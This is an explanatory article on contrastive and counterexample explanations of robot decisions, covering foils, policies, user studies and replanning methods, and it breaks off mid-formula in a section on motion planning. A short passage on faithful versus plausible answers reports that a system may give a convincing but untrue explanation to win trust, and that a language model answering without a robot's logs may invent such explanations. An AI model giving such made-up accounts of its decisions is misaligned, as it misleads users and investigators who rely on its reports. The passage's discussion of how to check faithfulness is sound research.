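# Contrastive and counterexample explanations of robot decisions

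## Why-questions, foils and robot policies

A contrastive explanation of a robot's decision gives the reason the robot did one thing rather than another. A counterexample explanation describes a case in which the robot breaks a requirement that someone had claimed it meets, such as always stopping for pedestrians. Both belong to explainable robotics, a field that tries to make the behaviour of autonomous machines understandable to the people who use, run, build or investigate them. Both usually deal with single cases, which is a large part of their appeal. Most people can follow a comparison between two routes, but few could follow the whole computation behind either. However, people then use the explanation to predict what the robot will do elsewhere, and an explanation that is correct for one case can lead to wrong predictions about another.

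Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building, and three corridors lead to its destination.

| Corridor | Length | People in it | Leftmost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 1 | yes |
| B | 30 m | 4 | no |
| C | 25 m | 0 | no |

The robot takes corridor A. Somebody standing nearby asks why.

### The unspoken "rather than"

The bystander may be wondering why the robot took A rather than the empty corridor C, why it did not wait until the one person in A had left, or why it was making the delivery at all. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For a robot, the fact is the action or plan it chose, and the foil is the alternative the question compares it with, whether or not anyone states it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who explained that he robbed banks because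 that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

The foil determines which causes count as an answer. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) treats this condition as the canonical statement of the contrastive view. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The government's failure to stock food may better explain that second contrast.

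Lipton was arguing against a looser test from another philosopher, David Lewis, who required only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford, and Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would fail Lipton's, because there would be a matching invitation from Oxford.

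Lipton left open some questions that matter a good deal for robots. His account works well when both cases happened, as with India in two different years. But the delivery robot never went down corridor C, so someone has to work out what would have happened there. Lipton also thought that a fact and its foil rarely differ in only one respect. Corridors A and C, for example, differ in length, position and the people in them. He did not settle what an explanation must cite when several differences favour the same outcome or opposing ones.

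*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people tend to ask about events they did not expect, and the foil is the event they expected instead. They want one or two of the very many causes, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. When explaining, they also fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Miller illustrates the role of the foil with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

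Most authors in Miller's review hold that every why-question has a foil, but some disagree. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some people ask a plain "why P?" with no alternative in mind, out of curiosity about the causal chain that led to P. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks that even if they are, traditional theories of explanation could deal with the contrast.

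How often people ask contrastive questions about robots and planners depends heavily on how one counts. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people about computer-produced plans in three scenarios, and classed 89.9% of them as contrastive. But 75 of the 168 took the form "why is action A in the plan, rather than not in it?", where the foil is just the absence of the fact. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, counted only the contrasts that people stated. Of the 1,893 questions they gathered from 100 people who had watched or read about household robots at work, 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative. So the claim that people ask contrastive questions rests mostly on alternatives they leave unstated. Assuming that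 the unstated alternative is "not doing it" does not help much. Lipton argued, as Miller reports, that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P.

### Policies and decision rules

An explanation of a robot's choice needs some description of how the robot chooses. A common one is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model with four main parts:

- A state *s* describes the situation at one moment: here, where the robot is, how long each corridor is and how many people are in it.
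- An action *a* is something the robot can do in that state, such as entering corridor A.
- The transition probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A robot that enters a corridor with one person in it might get straight through, or might have to stop.
- The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores the action. Many planners work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A designer might charge the robot a little for every second of travel and a great deal for a collision.

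The word "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy, written π, maps each situation *s* to the action *a* that the robot takes in it, so that π(*s*) = *a*. (Some policies give each action a probability instead.) Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γ^*t* *R*(*s_t*, *a_t*)], where *t* counts time steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Engineers can also create a policy without solving an MDP, by writing it by hand, for example as a behaviour tree (a branching arrangement of checks and actions), or by training a neural network to turn camera images into movements.

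A policy pairs states with actions but leaves out the decision rule, which is the criteria and computation that produce the pairing. Different rules can produce the same policy. For example, one robot might calculate the expected total reward of each corridor before it moves, while a second uses a neural network trained to pick the same action as the first in every state. Their policies are identical, but the second robot need not weigh travel time against collisions. If an engineer then raises the penalty for a collision, the first robot may change its routes, but the second will not change until somebody retrains it. A policy also does not determine the numbers inside a rule, because doubling every reward leaves the best action in each state the same.

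An onlooker who watches one trip through the building sees the robot's action in only one state, not its whole policy. A robot that always takes the shortest corridor would have entered A, and so would one that always takes the leftmost, so the onlooker can't tell which policy the robot follows.

Some of the literature uses "policy" in another sense. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use it for a norm that an agent should respect, such as a self-driving car's obligation to stop at a junction while pedestrians are crossing. In MDP terms, such a norm is a requirement on the policy, or one part of the decision rule.

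### Contrastive, counterfactual, counterexample

The bystander could put three rather different questions to the delivery robot.

"Why did you take corridor A rather than corridor C?" calls for a contrastive explanation. The answer compares two actions in the same situation, the fact π(*s*) and a foil *a′*, and should include only what distinguishes them.

The question "What would have had to be different for you to take corridor C?" calls for a counterfactual explanation. The answer keeps the policy π fixed and describes another state *s′*, normally as close as possible to the real one, for which π(*s′*) is the foil.

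A counterexample is a case that shows a claim about the robot's behaviour to be false. A person might request one by saying, "You must never enter a corridor with more than three people in it. Is there a situation in which you would?" The idea comes from logic and from formal verification, in which engineers use software to search a model of a system for violations of a stated requirement. A single case refutes a claim that the robot never does something. Refuting a claim about frequency, such as that fewer than one trip in a thousand ends in a collision, requires a set of cases whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The questioner does not need to have an alternative action in mind, but does need a requirement precise enough for a case to violate it.

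Writers often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as synonyms. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) objects to this on the ground that a counterfactual explanation states the changes to the input that would have produced the foil. The two are easy to confuse because both involve something that did not happen. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) place "why did I do this instead of that?" and "what if the state were different?" on the same rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, that of imagining, which sits above seeing and doing. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats a contrastive explanation as a special kind of counterfactual one, in which every change listed must be necessary to alter the decision. Miller keeps the terms apart by defining a foil as an alternative outcome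 and a counterfactual as a case in which the cause did not occur.

### Faithful and plausible answers

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action, and plausible if the listener finds it convincing. Miller makes a related distinction between explanation and justification. A justification shows why a decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. Someone who has never seen the delivery robot's software could write a sound justification for choosing corridor A.

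Miller points out that if a system explains itself to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause, even though the listener wanted to understand the decision. Listeners may not question such an explanation. According to *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), people commonly believe that a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct, although experience with a robot can change those beliefs.

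Wachowiak and colleagues discuss how a household robot might explain its decision about how much water to give the plants. A good reply might be that it measured the soil's moisture and compared the reading with a recommended target. If the robot actually pours the same amount into every pot, that reply is plausible but false. The researchers warn that a language model answering for a robot without access to its logs may make up such explanations. Asking listeners whether an answer satisfied them will not expose the problem, because their satisfaction reflects how plausible it sounds. To check faithfulness, someone needs access to the robot's records or code, or the chance to change the supposed cause and run the robot again.

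### Who asks, and what they need

The engineering association IEEE's draft transparency standard, *P7001*, distinguishes five groups who should be able to understand an autonomous system: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE has since ratified the standard. Operators and engineers also have their own needs, and the same explanation will rarely suit everyone.

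Users often want to know something simpler than why a robot acted. In the household study, 23.3% of the questions from people with little experience of robots were about details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% among more experienced people, who asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each question. Questions about potential problems averaged 4.01 out of 5, while why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest of twelve categories. This low rating contrasts with the attention researchers give to why-questions. However, the participants were judging short videos and written reports, few of which showed a robot failing.

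An operator, who supervises the robot and can overrule it, has to decide whether to accept a particular plan. Krarup and colleagues describe how people's questions changed during a project to automate drilling. At first people asked how the planning model worked in general, so they could check it. Once they trusted it, they asked more about the purpose of single actions and about the alternatives. An operator at that stage wants to know how much worse the foil would have been.

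Engineers usually ask why a robot did something so that they can fix it. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also needed for the engine to run, and removing one of those might only stop the car. The repair depends on finding the cause that makes the difference between smoking and running normally. To change a robot, an engineer also has to know its decision rule, since a repair that works under one rule may do nothing under another. Counterexamples are more directly useful to safety certifiers, who must judge whether a claim about the robot holds in general.

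An accident investigator asks what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a warehouse accident to see how such an inquiry would go. A volunteer in a powered exoskeleton (a wearable robot) scuffled with a colleague, went back to lifting boxes alone and ended up on the floor after a box fell on him. The senior manager in the scenario thought that nerves had made the wearer lose his grip. But every reading in the robot's data log had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the exoskeleton had lost power. The investigators could not be confident about what had happened in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings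 out of the log.

A loss of power shows up in almost any log, but a bad decision may not. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that investigators need the robot's internal states from the moments before an accident to discover why it decided wrongly. The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) accordingly covers control decisions as well as sensor and motor data. For the delivery robot, a record of position and speed would show that it entered corridor A, but not whether it had considered corridor C.

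## Working out which alternative the person has in mind

The delivery robot has to decide which alternative (the foil) the bystander has in mind before it can explain why it took corridor A. If it picks the wrong one, its reply may be true but answer a question the bystander didn't ask, and the bystander may not notice.

A foil is explicit if the person states it and implicit if the robot has to supply it. The robot can get one by asking the person, looking for it in the wording of the question, or predicting what the person expected. It can also avoid choosing one by giving an answer that covers every possible foil, but all four approaches have drawbacks.

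### Asking the person

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning assistant that lets a fire chief enter the foil. The chief can pick actions from a menu and put them in order, or can say something like "Why contact media firechief and why not contact media transportchief?" The software shows a transcript for the chief to confirm before it uses the foil. Speech works only if the chief gives the full name of each action, so the chief has to learn the planner's vocabulary.

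In RADAR-X, the chief can give a partial plan as the foil instead of writing out a whole one. A partial plan is a set of actions with some constraints on their order, and it stands for every complete plan that contains those actions and satisfies the constraints. In the paper's example, the chief expects the plan to include a social media post followed by a statement to the press. The planner's model does not allow the statement once the post has gone out, and the explanation gives the chief that one missing fact. Partial plans save typing, but they can make the explanation longer than necessary because it has to rule out every plan that fits the foil, including plans the chief never had in mind.

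People do not always want to name a foil, even when they have one in mind. Valmeekam and colleagues had 35 students choose a delivery plan and then showed them a different one, which was invalid according to what the students knew. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and the other 20 asked why it had suggested its plan rather than any other. But the students had no stake in the deliveries, and the researchers expect experts with strong preferences to ask about their own alternatives more often.

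### Looking for the foil in the question

Some questions already contain the foil. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks why a programming course is not in semester 3 of a computer-generated degree plan. The foil is the course being in semester 3, and the fact is its place in the plan. When the researchers passed this question straight to a language model, it replied that the move would upset the prerequisites of other courses. The model had assumed, without checking, that the alternative was impossible. So even when the foil is known, something still has to test it against the real constraints.

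In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language models translate the user's question for a planner, which does the testing. The models classify the question and match any goals it mentions to goals already defined in the planner. If nothing matches, a model writes the new goal as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If a model mistranslates the question, the user may get a correct answer to a different question.

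The written question "Why did you take corridor A?" does not contain a foil. In speech, stress can suggest one. Someone who asks "Why did *you* take corridor A?" may have expected a different robot to do it, while stress on "A" suggests a different corridor. Besch and Gerstenberg mention this cue but could not study it because their experiment used written text. A robot that turns speech into plain text before interpreting it would also lose the stress. The wording may also leave it unclear whether the person is asking about one decision or about how the robot decides in general, which Marfil and colleagues distinguish as local and global questions.

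If the wording gives no foil, a designer can set a default. Merhout and Inclezan use the opposite of what happened. If the question is why a vehicle drove down road A, their foil is that it did not, which they interpret as taking another route. This default is easy to apply and often sensible, but it would give the wrong foil for the bystander who wanted the delivery robot to wait.

### How people infer an unstated foil

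People work out which alternative a questioner has in mind every day. To study how, Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 people and showed them 15 short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

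About a quarter of the participants saw a why-question and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had meant. The other groups didn't see the why-question. Each answered a different question about the same alternatives, and the researchers checked which group's answers best predicted the first group's choices.

| What the group judged | Question | Correlation with chosen foils | Variance explained |
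|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

Hindsight expectation did best by a wide margin. The researchers think this is because the event changes which alternatives seem likely. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Beforehand, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may conclude that she is hot too or wants to help Frank, so the obvious alternative is that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning. A robot that copied this method would start from what it had just done and consider what else it could have done at that point, instead of using a forecast made before it acted.

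These results call for caution for two reasons. The researchers told participants to assume that the questioner knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas a bystander often knows much less than a robot about its task, or can see something its sensors missed. The questioner was also imaginary, so the results show which foils people infer but not how often those inferences are right. Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that explainers may favour foils for which they have a good answer. A designer could easily give a robot the same bias by letting it choose among the contrasts it can explain.

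The researchers then gave the task to four language models, collecting 50 answers per story from each. Llama-3.1-70B's most common foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in six and five, about what guessing would give with three options. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they chose, so even the better two did not seem to reason as people do. The newest of the four dates from 2025, and later models may do better. For now, the researchers suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil.

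### Predicting what the person expected

A robot that knows something about the person can make a more specific guess. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes keeping a list, for each user, of the actions that person would expect to follow each of the robot's actions. The robot uses the list to decide when it has done something surprising enough to explain. An expected action from the same list could also serve as the foil.

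Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, predict foils for an office that runs on if-then rules. A light outside the meeting room is orange because people are inside. Alice has seen most of them leave, expects a green light and asks for an explanation. The software looks for the rule she was probably expecting and scores the candidates on four points:

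- how far the rule's conditions overlap with those of the rule that fired
- whether Alice wrote the rule
- how often the rule has fired
- how often the system has explained the rule to her

It then combines the scores into a single number between 0 and 1. The rule that turns the light green when the room is empty gets 0.83. The rule that switches off all the lights in the evening gets 0.45, and Bob's rule that turns them blue when it is going to rain at lunchtime gets 0.36. So the software explains why the light is orange rather than green. The method has the advantage of needing only the rules and a log. But the researchers invented the counts for this example, tried only four scenarios and tested none of the predictions on users, so they have shown that the calculation can be done but not that it finds the alternative people expect.

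The best evidence on predicted foils comes from an experiment without a robot. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. Because many people would choose resistance training, the AI explains that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates is better for flexibility. It leaves out everything the two exercises have in common.

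To predict the foil, the researchers collected 100 unaided choices from 20 people and fitted a simple statistical model to them. Given two exercises, the model predicted which one a person would prefer with 69% accuracy. The foil was the model's highest-ranked choice other than the AI's suggestion. Using the AI's own second choice as the foil, a common shortcut, would have given the same result only 63% of the time.

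The main experiment compared five groups, with 628 people in all. Everyone answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone to measure how much they had learned.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards, adjusted for earlier score |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI suggestion with an ordinary, one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
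| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. They also learned more than the random-foil group, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that the prediction has to be good is fairly weak. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way. A random foil for a robot's decision might be much less plausible.

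The predicted foil also did at least as well as the person's own answer, which is exactly the alternative they had in mind. People who had to answer first felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw predicted foils. Asking people for their foil may have caused this, but the AI also told this group why their answers were worse than its own, and being contradicted could have had the same effect.

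Naming a foil can influence people too. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it, and this happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. When the AI was wrong, people shown predicted foils still followed it 58% of the time, the same rate as people shown one-sided explanations. The foil in those cases was usually an even worse exercise than the one the AI suggested.

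The experiment tested how well people learned to choose exercises, but not whether they understood how the AI chose them. Someone predicting a robot's behaviour needs that understanding. The method also requires records of what people would do in the robot's place, which are available for few robots.

### Answering for every possible foil

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives an algorithm that works with or without a stated foil. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that represents its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to.

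The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, its subgoals branch off below, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. Some goals require all of their branches, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require the agent to choose one, and each option can have a condition that must hold before the agent can take it. In Winikoff's example the agent wants coffee and can choose one of three ways to get it:

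- **Kitchen:** get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get free but poor coffee. This requires an available staff card.
- **Ann's office:** go to the office, get a coffee pod, get decent free coffee. This requires Ann to be there.
- **Shop:** go to the shop, pay, get good but expensive coffee. This requires money.

The agent has its own card and some money, a colleague's card is available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Somebody asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

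Without a foil, the algorithm collects three kinds of reason, which Winikoff takes from research on how people explain their own actions. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I want coffee" adds nothing to "I want kitchen coffee". Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the failed conditions that closed off other options. Valuings are preferences. If another option was open and the agent did not take it, the algorithm concludes that the agent valued it less. (In this basic version, an agent that picked between open options at random would also claim a preference.)

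A foil then works as a filter on these reasons:

1. The algorithm drops any goal that lies above both the fact and the foil, along with its conditions, since these cannot explain the difference between them.
2. It drops the conditions for earlier actions. Someone who asks about this action, Winikoff argues, is signalling that it was the first surprise.
3. Among the reasons that concern choices, it keeps those from the point where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, and from any later choice on the way to the fact.

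The full answer to the question about the card has six reasons, and the table shows which of them remain for each of two foils. The paper gives the answer for the colleague's card, and the last column comes from applying the same rules to the shop.

| Reason | Kind | Rather than a colleague's card? | Rather than going to the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have my own card | belief | kept | kept |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | valuing | kept | kept |
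| I want kitchen coffee | desire | dropped | kept |
| A staff card is available | belief | dropped | kept |
| Ann is not in her office | belief | dropped | kept |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | dropped | kept |

The four dropped reasons all concern the decision to have kitchen coffee, which either card would have allowed. If the foil is going to the shop, the person is asking about that decision, so the answer includes all four reasons. The action, the agent and the situation are the same in both columns. Someone who heard only the two-reason answer could not tell that the agent had also weighed the kitchen against the shop.

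The shop column also shows that the filter is rather coarse. Neither Ann's absence nor the agent's preference for its own card helps explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. Lipton's difference condition would exclude both, but the algorithm keeps every reason attached to the relevant choices, whether or not it involves the foil.

If the person does not state a foil, the algorithm has to find the valid ones. Intuitively, a valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken in place of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible runs of the program, so Winikoff uses a shortcut. The fact and the foil must both lie under a goal that offers a choice, and each must be a possible first action of its own option. Getting your own card therefore has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the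 shop is not one of them, because the agent would have to go there first.

This test excludes some natural questions. A colleague who meets the agent in the corridor might well ask why it is going to the kitchen, meaning rather than the shop, without saying so. But going to the kitchen is the second step of the agent's option, so that action has no valid foils. Taken literally, the algorithm would return an empty answer, and a working system would need a fallback, such as the full explanation.

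For an implicit foil, the algorithm works out the answer for each valid foil and combines them:

*E*(*X*/?) = ⋃ *E*(*X*/*f*), for every valid foil *f* of *X*

Here *X* is the fact and *E*(*X*/*f*) is the set of reasons for doing *X* rather than *f*. The combined answer includes every reason that appears in the answer for at least one foil, so it covers the person's real foil as long as that foil is among the valid ones. In the coffee example, however, the shop alone brings in all six reasons, so the combined answer is the same as the full one and the person has to read all of it.

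When the foil is stated, a contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and each of its valid foils. The median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than about ten reasons. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. But these comparisons used one known foil at a time, so they do not show how much shorter the combined answers are when the foil is implicit.

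A short answer is also of little use if it has the wrong foil. When Winikoff tested explanations on people, one contrastive answer was written as if they had expected a robot to flip a pancake by throwing it, and they preferred the full explanation. He recommends having users state the foil themselves. The coffee tree suggests they may not need to state it exactly. Going to the shop and going to Ann's office produce the same six reasons, so the agent does not have to find out which one the person expected. It only needs to know whether the card or the kitchen surprised them, which it could ask in one short question.

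## Comparing the chosen action with the consequences of the foil

Once the delivery robot has determined that the bystander meant corridor C, it must work out what would have happened there. The most common method is to impose the foil on the robot's software and report how the outcome differs from what the robot did. If corridor C would have added ten seconds to the trip, the robot can give that as its reason for taking corridor A.

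The designer of such a system has to decide what counts as taking the foil, what the robot does afterwards, and where the predictions come from. These decisions can greatly change the answer to the same question.

### Planning again with the foil imposed

Krarup and colleagues, who collected the 168 questions about plans, also built a system to answer them. It works in five steps:

1. The person asks a question, such as why the plan leaves out a certain action.
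2. The software turns the foil into a formal constraint, here that the plan must contain the action.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which describes the starting situation, the possible actions and the goals. Any plan that solves this restricted model also solves the original one.
4. The planner that produced the original plan solves the restricted model.
5. The software displays the new plan beside the original, with the costs of both, and colours the actions that differ.

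The person can then ask about the new plan, adding a second constraint to the first, or go back and try a different constraint. Krarup and colleagues point out that some people will end up preferring their own solution, perhaps because the planner's model of the task differs from theirs.

Their running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. The robots cannot be at the same shelf at the same time. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. In the best plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and moves on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

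Tom stops early in the plan at shelf 6, which holds pallet 2, so a person might well ask why Tom doesn't load it. To impose this foil, the software adds a marker to the model that becomes true once Tom has loaded pallet 2, and makes that marker a goal. An ordinary planner can solve the modified problem. In the new plan, Tom sets up both shelves, goes back to shelf 6 for the pallet and takes it to shelf 1, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 with pallet 1 for 11 minutes. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, 3.5 minutes longer than the original.

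Other kinds of question need other constraints. The table gives six questions about the same 20.0-minute plan.

| Question | Constraint | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom must load it at some point | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom move from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | Tom must not make that move | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 at minute 3 rather than load pallet 2? | Tom loads it at that moment, and everything earlier stays the same | None |
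| Why does Jerry deliver pallet 1 before pallet 2? | Jerry may deliver pallet 1 only after pallet 2 | 27.5 minutes |
| Why doesn't Jerry deliver pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | Jerry must deliver it then | None |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8 rather than at least eight minutes later? | Tom must do it at minute 16 or later | 27.5 minutes |

The side-by-side display shows how much worse a foil is, but not why. In the first row, the foil is slower because Tom can't set up shelf 1 while carrying a pallet, so it has to make the trip between shelves 6 and 1 three times instead of once. Somebody who knows the rules of the warehouse could work this out from the two schedules, but anyone else would learn only that the planner's choice was 3.5 minutes faster.

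People won't wait long for an answer, so the planner has to produce the second plan quickly. Krarup and colleagues tried randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. On every problem they report, planning for the median question took less than four seconds longer than planning for the original problem, although the worst question took almost two minutes longer.

### Infeasible, costlier or equally good

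If no plan can include the foil, there is no alternative plan to compare with the original, so a useful reply explains why the foil is impossible. In the third row of the table, Jerry is already carrying pallet 1 when Tom picks up pallet 2. No shelf is ready, and neither robot can prepare one while carrying a pallet, so neither can ever unload.

But Tom loading pallet 2 is also the foil in the first row, where it adds only 3.5 minutes. The first question lets the planner move the action to a better time, after Tom has set up both shelves, while the third fixes the time. A system that took "why didn't Tom load it then?" to mean "why didn't Tom load it at all?" would report a delay for an action that was impossible at that time.

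A planner can fail to find a plan even when one exists. Krarup and colleagues gave their planner three minutes for most problems, and for two small crew-scheduling problems it found no plan for any of the 20 questions about leaving an action out. Their interface reports such failures without interpreting them, so a user could not tell whether the action was essential or the planner had run out of time.

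When the foil is possible but makes the plan worse, the reply should say by how much and why. The difference depends on whether the foil has to serve a purpose. Suppose the person asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, which neither delivery needs. The planner adds a detour for Tom to set it up and then returns to the original plan, for a total of 23.0 minutes. This satisfies the constraint, but the plan would work just as well without the new action.

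Krarup and colleagues therefore tried a stricter constraint that requires the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4, immediately picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. This plan takes 29.0 minutes and still contains a pointless stop. Setting up shelf 4 therefore adds either three or nine minutes, depending on how the designer defines the foil.

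Sometimes the new plan is better than the original. Many planners return a valid plan rather than the best one, and a constraint can happen to lead the search to a better one. Krarup and colleagues recommend admitting that the new plan looks better and explaining what improved. An operator could then adopt it.

A tie needs a different reply. Suppose the delivery robot's planner adds a penalty of one point for every metre and five for every person in the corridor. Corridor A's penalty is 20 + 5 = 25, and corridor C's is 25 + 0 = 25. The robot would be wrong to say that A had the lower penalty, and saying that A was shorter would be true but misleading, because the person in A exactly cancels that advantage. The accurate reply is that the two were equally good and that something else decided the choice, such as the order in which the planner checked the corridors.

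*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes software that compares two plans on cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and distinguishes a tie from a conflict. In the paper's example, somebody asks a robot for a drink without saying which. Bringing tea takes six tasks and 27 seconds at a cost of 27, while bringing cola takes eight tasks and 59 seconds at a cost of 59. Tea is lower on all three measures, so the software rates it the better plan. If two plans match on all three, the software classes them as equivalent.

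The software rates one plan better than another only if it is better on all three qualities. It therefore rates neither plan better if one has a lower cost and the other is faster, or if their costs are equal and one is better on both other qualities. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer this rule as an example that users can replace, perhaps with one that gives the qualities different weights. A robot that has already acted can't leave the choice undecided, because something in its software chose the action.

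### Plans for several robots

When robots share a task, one robot may act because of what another has to do. Tom's move from shelf 1 to shelf 2 looks useless, because Tom has already set up both shelves. If the constraint forbids the move, Tom stays at shelf 1, where Jerry needs to unload pallet 2, so the planner has Tom deliver the pallet instead. A good explanation would be that Tom moved to get out of Jerry's way.

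This new plan is identical to the one for "why doesn't Tom load pallet 2?" and adds the same 3.5 minutes. The two questions need different explanations, so neither the plan nor the added time can be the whole answer. The software would have to pick out the part of the comparison that is relevant to the question.

The last row of the table shows how Tom's delay affects Jerry. Tom sets up shelf 1 at minute 17 instead of minute 8, and then takes four minutes to leave. Jerry has to wait for the shelf, and the whole job finishes 7.5 minutes late. Tom does nothing useful with the time it gains. The software has to plan again for the whole team because a comparison of Tom's actions alone would show its later start but not Jerry's delay.

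The planner can also satisfy a constraint on one robot by giving the work to the other. When the person asks why Jerry delivered pallet 1 first, the new plan has Jerry deliver pallet 2 and Tom deliver pallet 1. The person probably wanted Jerry to make both deliveries in the opposite order, and would have to add a second constraint to get that. Similarly, for the question about minutes 11 to 13, if the constraint only forbids Jerry to deliver pallet 2 outside those minutes, the planner gives the delivery to Tom and finishes in 23.5 minutes. If Jerry has to deliver it during those minutes, there is no plan.

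### Continuous motion

A warehouse planner picks from a list of actions, which makes it fairly easy to state a foil. A robot arm reaching for a door handle moves through a continuous range of positions. Its plan is a trajectory, which gives the angle of every joint at each moment. To ask "why this trajectory rather than that one?", a person has to draw the other trajectory, and may well draw one that the robot can't follow.

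Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, deal with this by correcting the question. In one of their simulations, a Toyota robot reaches for a handle, and an imaginary user asks why it doesn't approach from the front. The user draws the expected trajectory, ξ_B, by setting two points along it. The planner first checks ξ_B against its constraints and finds that the robot would hit an object behind it. It then looks for a similar trajectory that satisfies the constraints, by minimising

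*C*[ξ] + α Σ_*t* ‖ξ(*t*) − ξ_B(*t*)‖²

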